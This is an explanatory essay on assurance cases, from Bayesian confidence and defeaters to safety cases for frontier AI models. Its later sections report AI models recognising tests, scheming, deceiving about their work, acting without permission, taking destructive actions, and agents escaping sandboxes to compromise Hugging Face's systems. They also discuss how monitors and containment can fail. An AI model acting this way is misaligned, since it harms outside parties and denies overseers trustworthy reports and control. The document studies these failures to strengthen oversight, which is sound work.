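*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also separates what was measured from what the measurement is supposed to show, using the example of American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. But the measurements came only from planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engines were not coming back, so the engines needed the extra armour. A carmaker would make a similar mistake if it tested its software only on signs that the software had managed to detect.

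### How much the evidence discriminates

Evidence can agree with a claim without giving much reason to believe it. If every test sign was clean, a classifier that fails on dirty signs would have passed as easily as one that reads them well. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking for this with a measure that I. J. Good developed from his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing,

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

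where E is the evidence and C the claim. The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true.

High confidence after a test can also come mostly from confidence before it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an invented example in which a correct program passes its tests with probability 98.5 percent and an incorrect one with probability 33 percent, partly because the method of judging the answers is unreliable. The example's assumptions make the program 98.5 percent likely to be correct before the test. A pass only triples the odds, which raises that probability to 99.5 percent.

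More evidence of the same kind may therefore add little. Suppose the assessor is 80 percent confident that the sign classifier works both by day and by night. Another daylight test, which it would pass in either case, leaves her at 80 percent. Suppose that it would pass a night test with probability 95 percent if the claim is true and 20 percent if it is false. A pass at night then raises her confidence to

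(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.95.

### Whether every step should be deductive

In earlier work, Rushby treated the argument of an assurance case as inductive overall. Since 2020, he and Bloomfield have promoted a stricter method called Assurance 2.0, which aims to make the steps of the argument "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". By 2024, they argued that if a step's supporting claims strongly suggest its conclusion without guaranteeing it, either the step is fallacious or a supporting claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

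*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses an example by Holloway in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The case for Tim as a safe driver is that he has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual. All of this could be true of a boy who has never driven on ice. To make the step deductive, the father would have to add the premise that these facts are enough to make Tim safe on tonight's roads, which would give him a reason to check the weather forecast.

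Engineers face the same problem when they argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each of its hazards. This step is deductive only if they add the premise that their list covers every hazard, alone and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a premise a *side-claim*, and suggest supporting this one with evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That is a good reason to trust the list, but diligent people using accepted methods have missed hazards before, so the support for the side-claim is still inductive.

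Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of a case are only "reasonable or plausible", so its conclusion is no more certain than they are. They call their approach *natural language deductivism*, a term from Govier, who used it as a criticism. Rushby's earlier view and the newer one therefore disagree more about where to record doubts than about how certain a case can be. Confining doubt to the evidence and the stated premises spares reviewers from having to guess how strong each step is supposed to be.

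A deductive form is worth very little if the side-claims are unsupported. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers complete an unfinished step with a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here", which makes the step deductive even though nothing supports the side-claim. This placeholder is a useful reminder during development but would be worthless in a finished case.

The 2025 edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard favours the stricter view, but some work, such as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), still uses the earlier, looser definition.

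### Looking for defeaters

Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, part of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed basing confidence on the doubts that engineers have eliminated. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, took the idea from Francis Bacon's eliminative induction. They write an inference from evidence E to a claim C in the form

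if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

Here R, S and T are defeaters, and the dots are there because nobody ever knows the complete list. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, which in the traffic-sign case might be these:

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim. Recordings from customers' cars show the classifier misreading one sign in 50.
- An *undermining* defeater makes a premise doubtful. The engineers who checked the classifier's answers did not know the signs well and marked some wrong answers as right.
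- An *undercutting* defeater gives a condition under which the claim may be false although the premises are true. The cars will drive in snow, and there was no snow in the tests.

The third doubt undercuts the inference only in the inductive version of the case. The deductive version is valid, so there the doubt undermines the matching premise instead.

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by how many defeaters, or reasons for doubt, engineers have identified and how many of those they have eliminated. A team that has found six and eliminated five can report five out of six. This means that one identified doubt remains, but it is not the probability that the claim is true. The count also depends on how people divide their doubts, since listing rain, snow and fog separately instead of as "bad weather" turns one defeater into three. A team could also improve its score by ending the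 search early. The method is therefore more useful for directing work than for comparing systems. Engineers have applied this style of argument to real systems, including the one that protects the machinery of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the case. The claim it affects counts as unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt. Suppose a reviewer writes that the tests included no snow. The carmaker might refute the doubt by showing that the cars will operate only where it never snows. It might accept the doubt as correct and test the classifier in snow, or change the claim to exclude snow. Or it might judge that snow is too rare to matter and record a *residual doubt*. Residual doubts have to stay small in total, because many minor ones may be unacceptable together.

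If the doubt is correct and the carmaker doesn't address it, the top claim is unsupported but could still be true, because the classifier might read snow-covered signs well. Inferring that a claim is false because an argument for it has failed is a fallacy called *denying the antecedent*.

The search ends when the case is *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors have considered all credible doubts and are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Goodenough and colleagues write, however, that engineers can never identify every defeater, any more than every hazard, because a system's surroundings may change and people may use it in ways that nobody imagined. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a case can be indefeasible without being certain, as long as no *credible* new information would change the assessment.

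This is a reasonable standard for systems whose failures engineers have studied for decades. It is harder to meet for a classifier, because a rule that fits the training data can fail outside them in endlessly many ways, and most reviewers would not think of a doubt like "reversed if outdoors". So a team may stop finding doubts about a learned system only because it has run out of ideas.

Confirmation bias is another worry, because the people who write an assurance case are trying to show that the system is safe. Outside reviewers help, but they usually arrive late. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. However, a completely independent team might build such a different argument that its objections do not apply to the original. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby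 said that they had yet to evaluate countercases, and in 2024 they wrote that the best ways of finding and handling defeaters still needed evaluation. Countercases probably help, but they do not report an experiment that measures how much.

### Putting a number on confidence

The calculation that gave 85 percent used two premises. For larger cases, researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the parts. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve of them in 2016. The proposers had usually supported a technique with one example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway varied these examples and report that nine of the twelve techniques then gave implausible answers.

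In one example, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated the two hazards on their list. With 85 percent confidence that the list was complete, the technique gave 89.5 percent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.01 percent, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 percent. Techniques that take averages have a related fault. If 19 supporting claims have 95 percent confidence and one has 5 percent, the average is 90.5 percent, even if the weak claim is about something critical, such as the brakes.

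Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service. They want controlled experiments or historical studies, since a worked example can't provide that validation.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the techniques try to judge an argument's soundness and strength at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound. They would reject a case whose list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete, so nobody would calculate a confidence level for it. If somebody did, the method would multiply the 90 percent confidence about the two hazards by the 0.01 percent confidence that the list is complete and get 0.009 percent.

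This answers the particular examples but does not explain how to calculate confidence in a sound case. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidences, or add up the doubts as in the traffic-sign case. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give very low figures for any large case and take almost no account of how the claims fit together. Their new method has a different formula for each way the claims can fit together. The table gives results for a claim with three supporting claims, in which the assessor has 90, 85 and 80 percent confidence.

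| How the three claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each covers its own third of the problem | 85% |
| Each removes doubts about the whole problem, but the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest | 90% |
| Each removes doubts about the whole problem, independently of the others | 99.7% |

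So the same three judgments can give anything from 55 to 99.7 percent, depending on how we judge the claims to be related. The traffic-sign case belongs in the first row because it needs both its premises and we assumed nothing about how they are related.

The new method can still give odd results. In one worked example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and *static analysis*, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 percent. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5 percent. But if the assessor is only 90 percent sure that they are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 percent by 90 percent and get about 89.5 percent, which is less than testing gave alone.

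A second line of argument can legitimately lower confidence if it casts doubt on the first, as Goodenough and colleagues note from work by Littlewood and David Wright. Nothing like that happens here. Even if static analysis added nothing, the assessor would still have her 95 percent from testing. Her confidence should therefore be about

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.99.

The published figure is safe as a minimum, but as an estimate it is much like the results that Graydon and Holloway objected to.

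In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby themselves wrote that the absolute values matter little, and that the numbers are for comparing arguments or deciding where more work is needed. One reason for this limit, given in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), is that robust figures for the claims at the bottom of the tree are hard to obtain. Calculating confidence also takes time. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites earlier findings that the extra effort discourages engineers from using such methods, and offers a model for estimating it in advance.

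### Learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their 2024 account mainly for conventional systems. They say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. In their 2022 report, they warn that it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why a system built with machine learning should have a claimed property, because such a system lacks the kind of design that could supply the reasons. An alternative is to place the learned component in a larger system that depends on it very little. For instance, a car could compare each speed limit it reads with the limit on a map and obey the lower one.

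The University of York's method AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021 by Richard Hawkins and colleagues, accepts that the component is learned and asks for an argument about each stage of its development:

1. *Scoping.* Engineers state what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, and in what environment.
2. *Requirements.* They turn this into requirements on performance and robustness that they can check, such as a maximum error rate for signs at a given distance.
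3. *Data.* They justify the claim that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they keep some data apart for verification.
4. *Learning.* They explain their choice of model and training method and test the result internally.
5. *Verification.* They show, with evidence independent of development, that the model meets its requirements.
6. *Deployment.* They integrate the model into the system, test it there, and plan for errors and broken assumptions in use.

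The matching premise of the traffic-sign case comes up mainly in the work on data and deployment. AMLAS provides a template for each argument, so a team is less likely to forget a stage. But the team can fill in the template for arguing that the data is complete and still have overlooked a kind of sign.

Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), connect doubts about such cases to the complexity of the task, its environment and the model. They look for weaknesses in an argument's stated context, evidence and inferences. For the sign classifier, the context includes the description of the roads, which may be incomplete. The evidence may be weaker than it looks if the 3,000 test signs are 3,000 video frames of 200 signs, because errors on frames of the same sign are not independent. The inference from a low error rate to a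 safe car is also doubtful, because misreading a stop sign is much worse than misreading a parking sign.

Herd and several co-authors have also proposed arguments that cover what happens if an assumption is violated. A simple formula in the 2025 report by Bloomfield and Rushby shows why this matters. If P is the probability that the argument for a system is correct, the overall risk is

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

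where R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct and R₂ the risk if it is not. In the traffic-sign case, P is 0.85 and R₁ is an error rate of at most 0.001. If nothing is known about the classifier when conditions don't match, R₂ could be 1, and the expected error rate could be as high as 15 percent. If the carmaker has good evidence that the rate stays below 5 percent even on unfamiliar roads, the expected rate is below

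0.85 × 0.001 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.00835,

or less than one sign in 100.

Guidance for aircraft and road vehicles deals with the matching premise largely through the operating domain, the conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define this domain, show that their data represent it, and monitor whether inputs stay within it. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) calls for an assurance argument and ties the safety requirements to the inputs that the AI system has to handle. Neither document has the force of law, and a PAS, or publicly available specification, is a step short of a full ISO standard.

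A carmaker that follows this approach claims only that its classifier is safe within the stated domain. The matching premise becomes three claims: that the data represent the domain, that the car uses the classifier only inside it, and that the domain description includes everything that affects performance. The carmaker can check the first by comparing its data with samples from the roads, and support the second with sensors and a fallback. The third is the hardest to support. If the domain specifies country, road type, light and weather, and the country introduces a new typeface for its signs, a monitor that checks those four conditions will raise no alarm.

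## Safety claims for frontier AI models

A carmaker can describe, if incompletely, the roads, light and weather in which its sign classifier has to work. The conditions of use are much harder to describe for *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, because people use them for almost anything they can put into words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published sketches of safety cases for such systems in 2024. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety, the aim of guaranteed safe AI, probably infeasible. It asked instead for a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

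### No fixed domain and no fixed version

Engineers begin a safety case by drawing a *system boundary* around the parts of the world they are responsible for. They then state the operating domain and usually limit the claim to intended use. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, so it is unclear how to use the methods or whether they work.

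A safety claim about a model that can write programs, search the web and work on a task for days might or might not cover the programs it writes and the other copies of the model it can reach. Limiting the claim to intended use would leave out criminal use, which is one of the main reasons for making a safety claim about such a model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is about deployment "in a given context". However, the developer of a general-purpose model learns much of the context only after people start using it.

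Frontier models also keep changing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI planned to use automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, to keep up with models that it updates without full retraining. Rerunning old tests on a new version is a good way to catch known failures that return. It is less likely to reveal new kinds of failure, because people wrote the tests with earlier versions in mind.

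Rare failures matter when a model is heavily used. The researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, warns of problems that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, there is a 97 percent chance that 3,000 test conversations will contain no such failure, but a hundred million conversations with the public would contain about a thousand.

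### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its written reasoning mentions this. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, which researchers can read, before they answer. In one example published by OpenAI, the user has told the model not to use code. The model's chain of thought includes the option of using code anyway, the question of whether anyone would know, and a decision to obey because the code would be visible. Someone who saw only the answer would record a success, but it is weak evidence about what the model does when it expects nobody to see.

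The bound for clean trials assumes that test runs are a fair sample of use. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests, but recognises 90 percent of them as tests, always behaves well when it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only the other 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.001 to 0.01. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no bound, however many it passes.

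*Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), from the British organisation Apollo Research, describes *scheming* as AI systems hiding their true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published experiments on training meant to prevent scheming. They gave models opportunities to act covertly, for instance by withholding information from the user, and compared how often the models did so before and after the training. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. They also searched the models' reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, which rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. Models acted covertly less often when they reasoned that the situation was a test than when they did not. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests.

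If a model recognised only 20.6 percent of tests, and these were a random selection, 2,382 of 3,000 clean runs would still count, and the bound would rise only to about 0.0013. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It may also recognise the most important tests most often, because a scene with an unguarded password and an obvious motive to steal it looks more artificial than a request to tidy a spreadsheet. The unrecognised runs would then include too few situations where the model is likely to misbehave.

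Results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report on capabilities and safety published with the model, Anthropic says that rates of evaluation awareness are significant and that the model does not always verbalise it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that verbalised awareness in that model was higher than in other recent Claude models by one measure, but lower according to data from the auditing tool Petri. He adds that Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

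Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than the evidence from a failed one. If a model misbehaves even when it could recognise that it is being tested, there is good reason to expect it to misbehave in use. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

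### A safety case about cyberattacks

The example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, is an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. They adapt a template by Goemans and colleagues. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and two claims support it:

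1. The model would not make attackers any better at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
2. The model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

One piece of evidence for the first claim is that the model scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of tasks. The test record directly establishes that the model got this score, so Barrett and colleagues would give that statement a probability of 1. Extending the result to "any realistic setting" is an inductive step that requires assuming that the tasks cover what attackers do, that the model performed as well as it could in the test, and that attackers could not improve it with their own tools or data.

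Barrett and colleagues examine the second claim in detail, using invented figures. In their example, the developer would take the model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack, and no novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of detection. The conclusion is that a novel attack made with AI will not exceed that amount in seven days either. This inference extrapolates from attacks by people to attacks by a new kind of system, so it needs the premise that AI does not make attacks spread faster or do more damage.

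The seven-day limit depends on claims that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and that the developer then revises the safety case and takes the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. Barrett and colleagues make the step deductive by adding the side-claim that these activities follow one another without delay. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency procedure, with a further side-claim that the test represents real conditions. Staff may follow a procedure in a drill but not when it would cost the company a lot of money. The claim about monitoring is also doubtful, because attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited a weakness for a long time before anyone noticed.

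To quantify such doubts, Barrett and colleagues used the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In place of human experts, they used fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers stayed stable.

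| Doubt about the case | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut the model down | 67% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% |
| Combined scores may miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers may not see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Attackers' own datasets may undermine the evaluation | 73% |
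| The model may scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

The most likely of these doubts has a 73 percent probability of holding, so the probability that none of them holds is at most 27 percent, regardless of how they are related. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove or reduce most of them.

They first tried the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the copies' probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', meaning they matched more closely how often the events happened. Those questions had definite answers, but a claim such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" will never get one, so using the method here extrapolates to a different kind of question. The standard deviations of 4 to 7 points in the final estimates show only that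 the copies agreed. Fifty copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, much as programs written by separate teams fail on the same difficult inputs.

Even with better estimates, high confidence in a safety case is hard to reach, because the doubts about its components add up. Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a fragment with seven components, all of them needed. For 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, each component requires about 99.3 percent. They think it would be very hard to justify such a figure for a forecast about executives' behaviour, and the whole case contains many more than seven components. Several independent arguments for the same claim might help. Standards prescribe how much assurance work is enough for car electronics and aircraft software, but no standard does so for frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence, because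 trying to estimate it exposes weak points in the case.

Since then, the inability argument has become much harder to make for the strongest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. A developer of such models needs to argue that it can control them, or that they can be trusted not to use their abilities for harm.

### A system card as an argument

Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5 card that the model's behaviour in tests is roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. The card also discloses that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that they are transgressive. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low",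 though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. To get from comparisons between models to a conclusion about risk, a reader needs an argument like this:

> The earlier model poses very little risk in use. The new model behaves about as well as the earlier one in tests. Therefore the new model poses very little risk in use.

The argument is inductive, and so is the support for its first premise. The argument becomes deductive if we add the premise that models which behave equally well in tests pose equal risks in use. That premise is doubtful because the new model may be more capable, in which case the same misbehaviour would do more damage, and because it may recognise more tests. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test and misbehave in 2 percent of all other cases. If the older model recognises 20 percent of tests and the newer one 60 percent, their measured rates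 of misbehaviour are 1.6 and 0.8 percent. The newer model looks twice as safe, although both misbehave at the same rate in use.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* identifies such assumptions in the earlier card. It argues that chain-of-thought monitors miss reasoning the model does not write down, that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that the AI systems judging the model come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It praises the card for stating its limits honestly, and concludes that some verdicts are too confident but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

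The earlier model's record only weakly supports the first premise if the feared event is rare and very harmful. Mowshowitz argues that risk can keep rising until a disaster happens, and that not having had one so far should reassure us only modestly.

### The isolation assumption that failed in July 2026

Testing a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. OpenAI measures how well its models can carry out cyberattacks with some safeguards switched off, so that the results show their full ability. It ran these tests in *sandboxes*, computer environments meant to be isolated from the internet. The argument for running them safely was roughly this:

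> Nothing a model does in the sandbox affects anything outside it. The model will act only in the sandbox. Therefore the test will harm nobody outside the sandbox.

The argument is valid, but its premises were false. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents (models that can use software tools to carry out a task) in these tests reached the internet in July and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The report states that OpenAI's controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The isolation premise was therefore itself an induction from what people and earlier models had been able to do, and these agents could do more.

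OpenAI also had evidence against the premise. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that it did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service. They took it offline, and over two days OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, but within a day agents were reaching the internet through a previously unknown weakness, so blocking the known ones had not shown that there were no others.

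The incident also undermined the usual assumptions that test runs are independent and that a score shows what one agent can do by itself. The agents were sharing information and credentials across runs, so a success in one run could depend on a discovery in another. The research organisation METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In Long's terms, OpenAI had drawn a boundary around each agent and its sandbox, but the agents were working as parts of a larger system.

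We cannot infer from the incident how often OpenAI's released products would do something similar, because much of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI concludes that its production safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but this claim needs its own evidence because those safeguards were not in place during the incident. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, in which case better isolation would address only part of the cause.

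### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier *reinforcement learning* run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. It therefore offers guidelines for future arguments rather than a finished safety case.

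The technical guidelines suggest an argument with three layers. Better training makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful, containment limits what an attempt can do, and monitoring lets staff stop it. The layers multiply each other's protection only if they fail independently, which is doubtful because one cause could defeat all of them. For instance, a more capable model might be better both at escaping a sandbox and at hiding its intentions from a monitor. OpenAI's report on the incident lists independent controls among its lessons.

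The argument for containment is also inductive. OpenAI recommends letting checkpoints (saved versions of a frontier model in training) attack the sandbox so that staff can find and close gaps. If the checkpoints find no gaps, that supports the claim that the sandbox will contain models with similar abilities. But further training is meant to produce a more capable model. A safety case for the rest of the run therefore needs the premise that later checkpoints will not find gaps that earlier ones missed, or that staff will repeat the test often enough to keep up with the model's abilities.

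The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that bear more directly on evaluation awareness. Under these guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for its written reasoning could learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. A threshold on verbalised awareness misses any awareness the model never puts into words. According to the newspaper, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

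Under other guidelines, several senior managers could each veto a run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These rules support the claim that somebody will act on evidence about the model, though they are not themselves such evidence. The alert rule alone would not have been enough on 27 June, because staff responded and then let the evaluation continue.

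Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that they rely on enumerating risks, which raises the familiar problem of showing that a list of hazards is complete. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would give developers more evidence, since attempts are more frequent than successes.

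### Tests from real use and monitoring after release

Developers can repair the sampling premise by making tests resemble use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that employees using a new long-running model had seen failures that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in use.

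This is better evidence than a good score alone, because OpenAI compared the test results with what happened afterwards. But tests built from past failures cover only the kinds of failure that have already occurred. Employees may also use a model differently from the public, and few are likely to use it for crime. Copying real tasks more closely should make tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use, though it may still detect small differences.

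Better containment during training can make it harder to justify claims about how a model will behave in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) stated that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This protects outsiders during training, but many customers will give the model internet access, so its behaviour in training becomes less representative of use. OpenAI's answer is to move from sandboxes to use by employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each step. Each step is a smaller change than going straight from sandbox to public release, but reviewers still have to extrapolate from one stage to the next.

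OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses with tools. Monitoring changes the claim from "the model will not fail" to "we will notice a failure in time to limit the harm". The second claim is easier to support for frequent and minor failures, but monitoring gives less assurance against sudden and irreversible harm. In the July incident, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July.

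A monitor that reads the chain of thought also depends on the model writing down what matters. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let automated graders see the chain of thought in some training runs, and investigated whether this had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Developers therefore need to check even the safeguards they have already adopted.

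### Outside evaluators and audits

Outside reviewers can help correct confirmation bias, but what they can find depends on what the company shows them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis covers the attack, but the warnings in May and June fell outside that period. The public learned of those warnings from OpenAI's own report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes that report's account of the missed signals.

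Outsiders also need measurements that they can reproduce. The Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) describes OpenAI's later proposal that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Third parties cannot verify the figures OpenAI published because they come from its internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a threshold.

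*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government define hazard levels and place independent examiners inside AI companies, as it does with large banks and nuclear power plants. Examiners who are present while a company makes decisions can ask for records that nobody would think to send them. A legal audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, could have a similar benefit if the law, rather than the developer, determines what auditors may see.

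An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it describes, reported the failures and followed its own rules for alerts. These checks support the premise that the published evidence is complete and accurate. They do not establish that the tests resemble next year's use, because neither the company nor the auditor can sample it yet. But an auditor might have found the May and June warnings before the tests resumed, and those warnings were enough to show that the isolation premise was unsafe to rely on.
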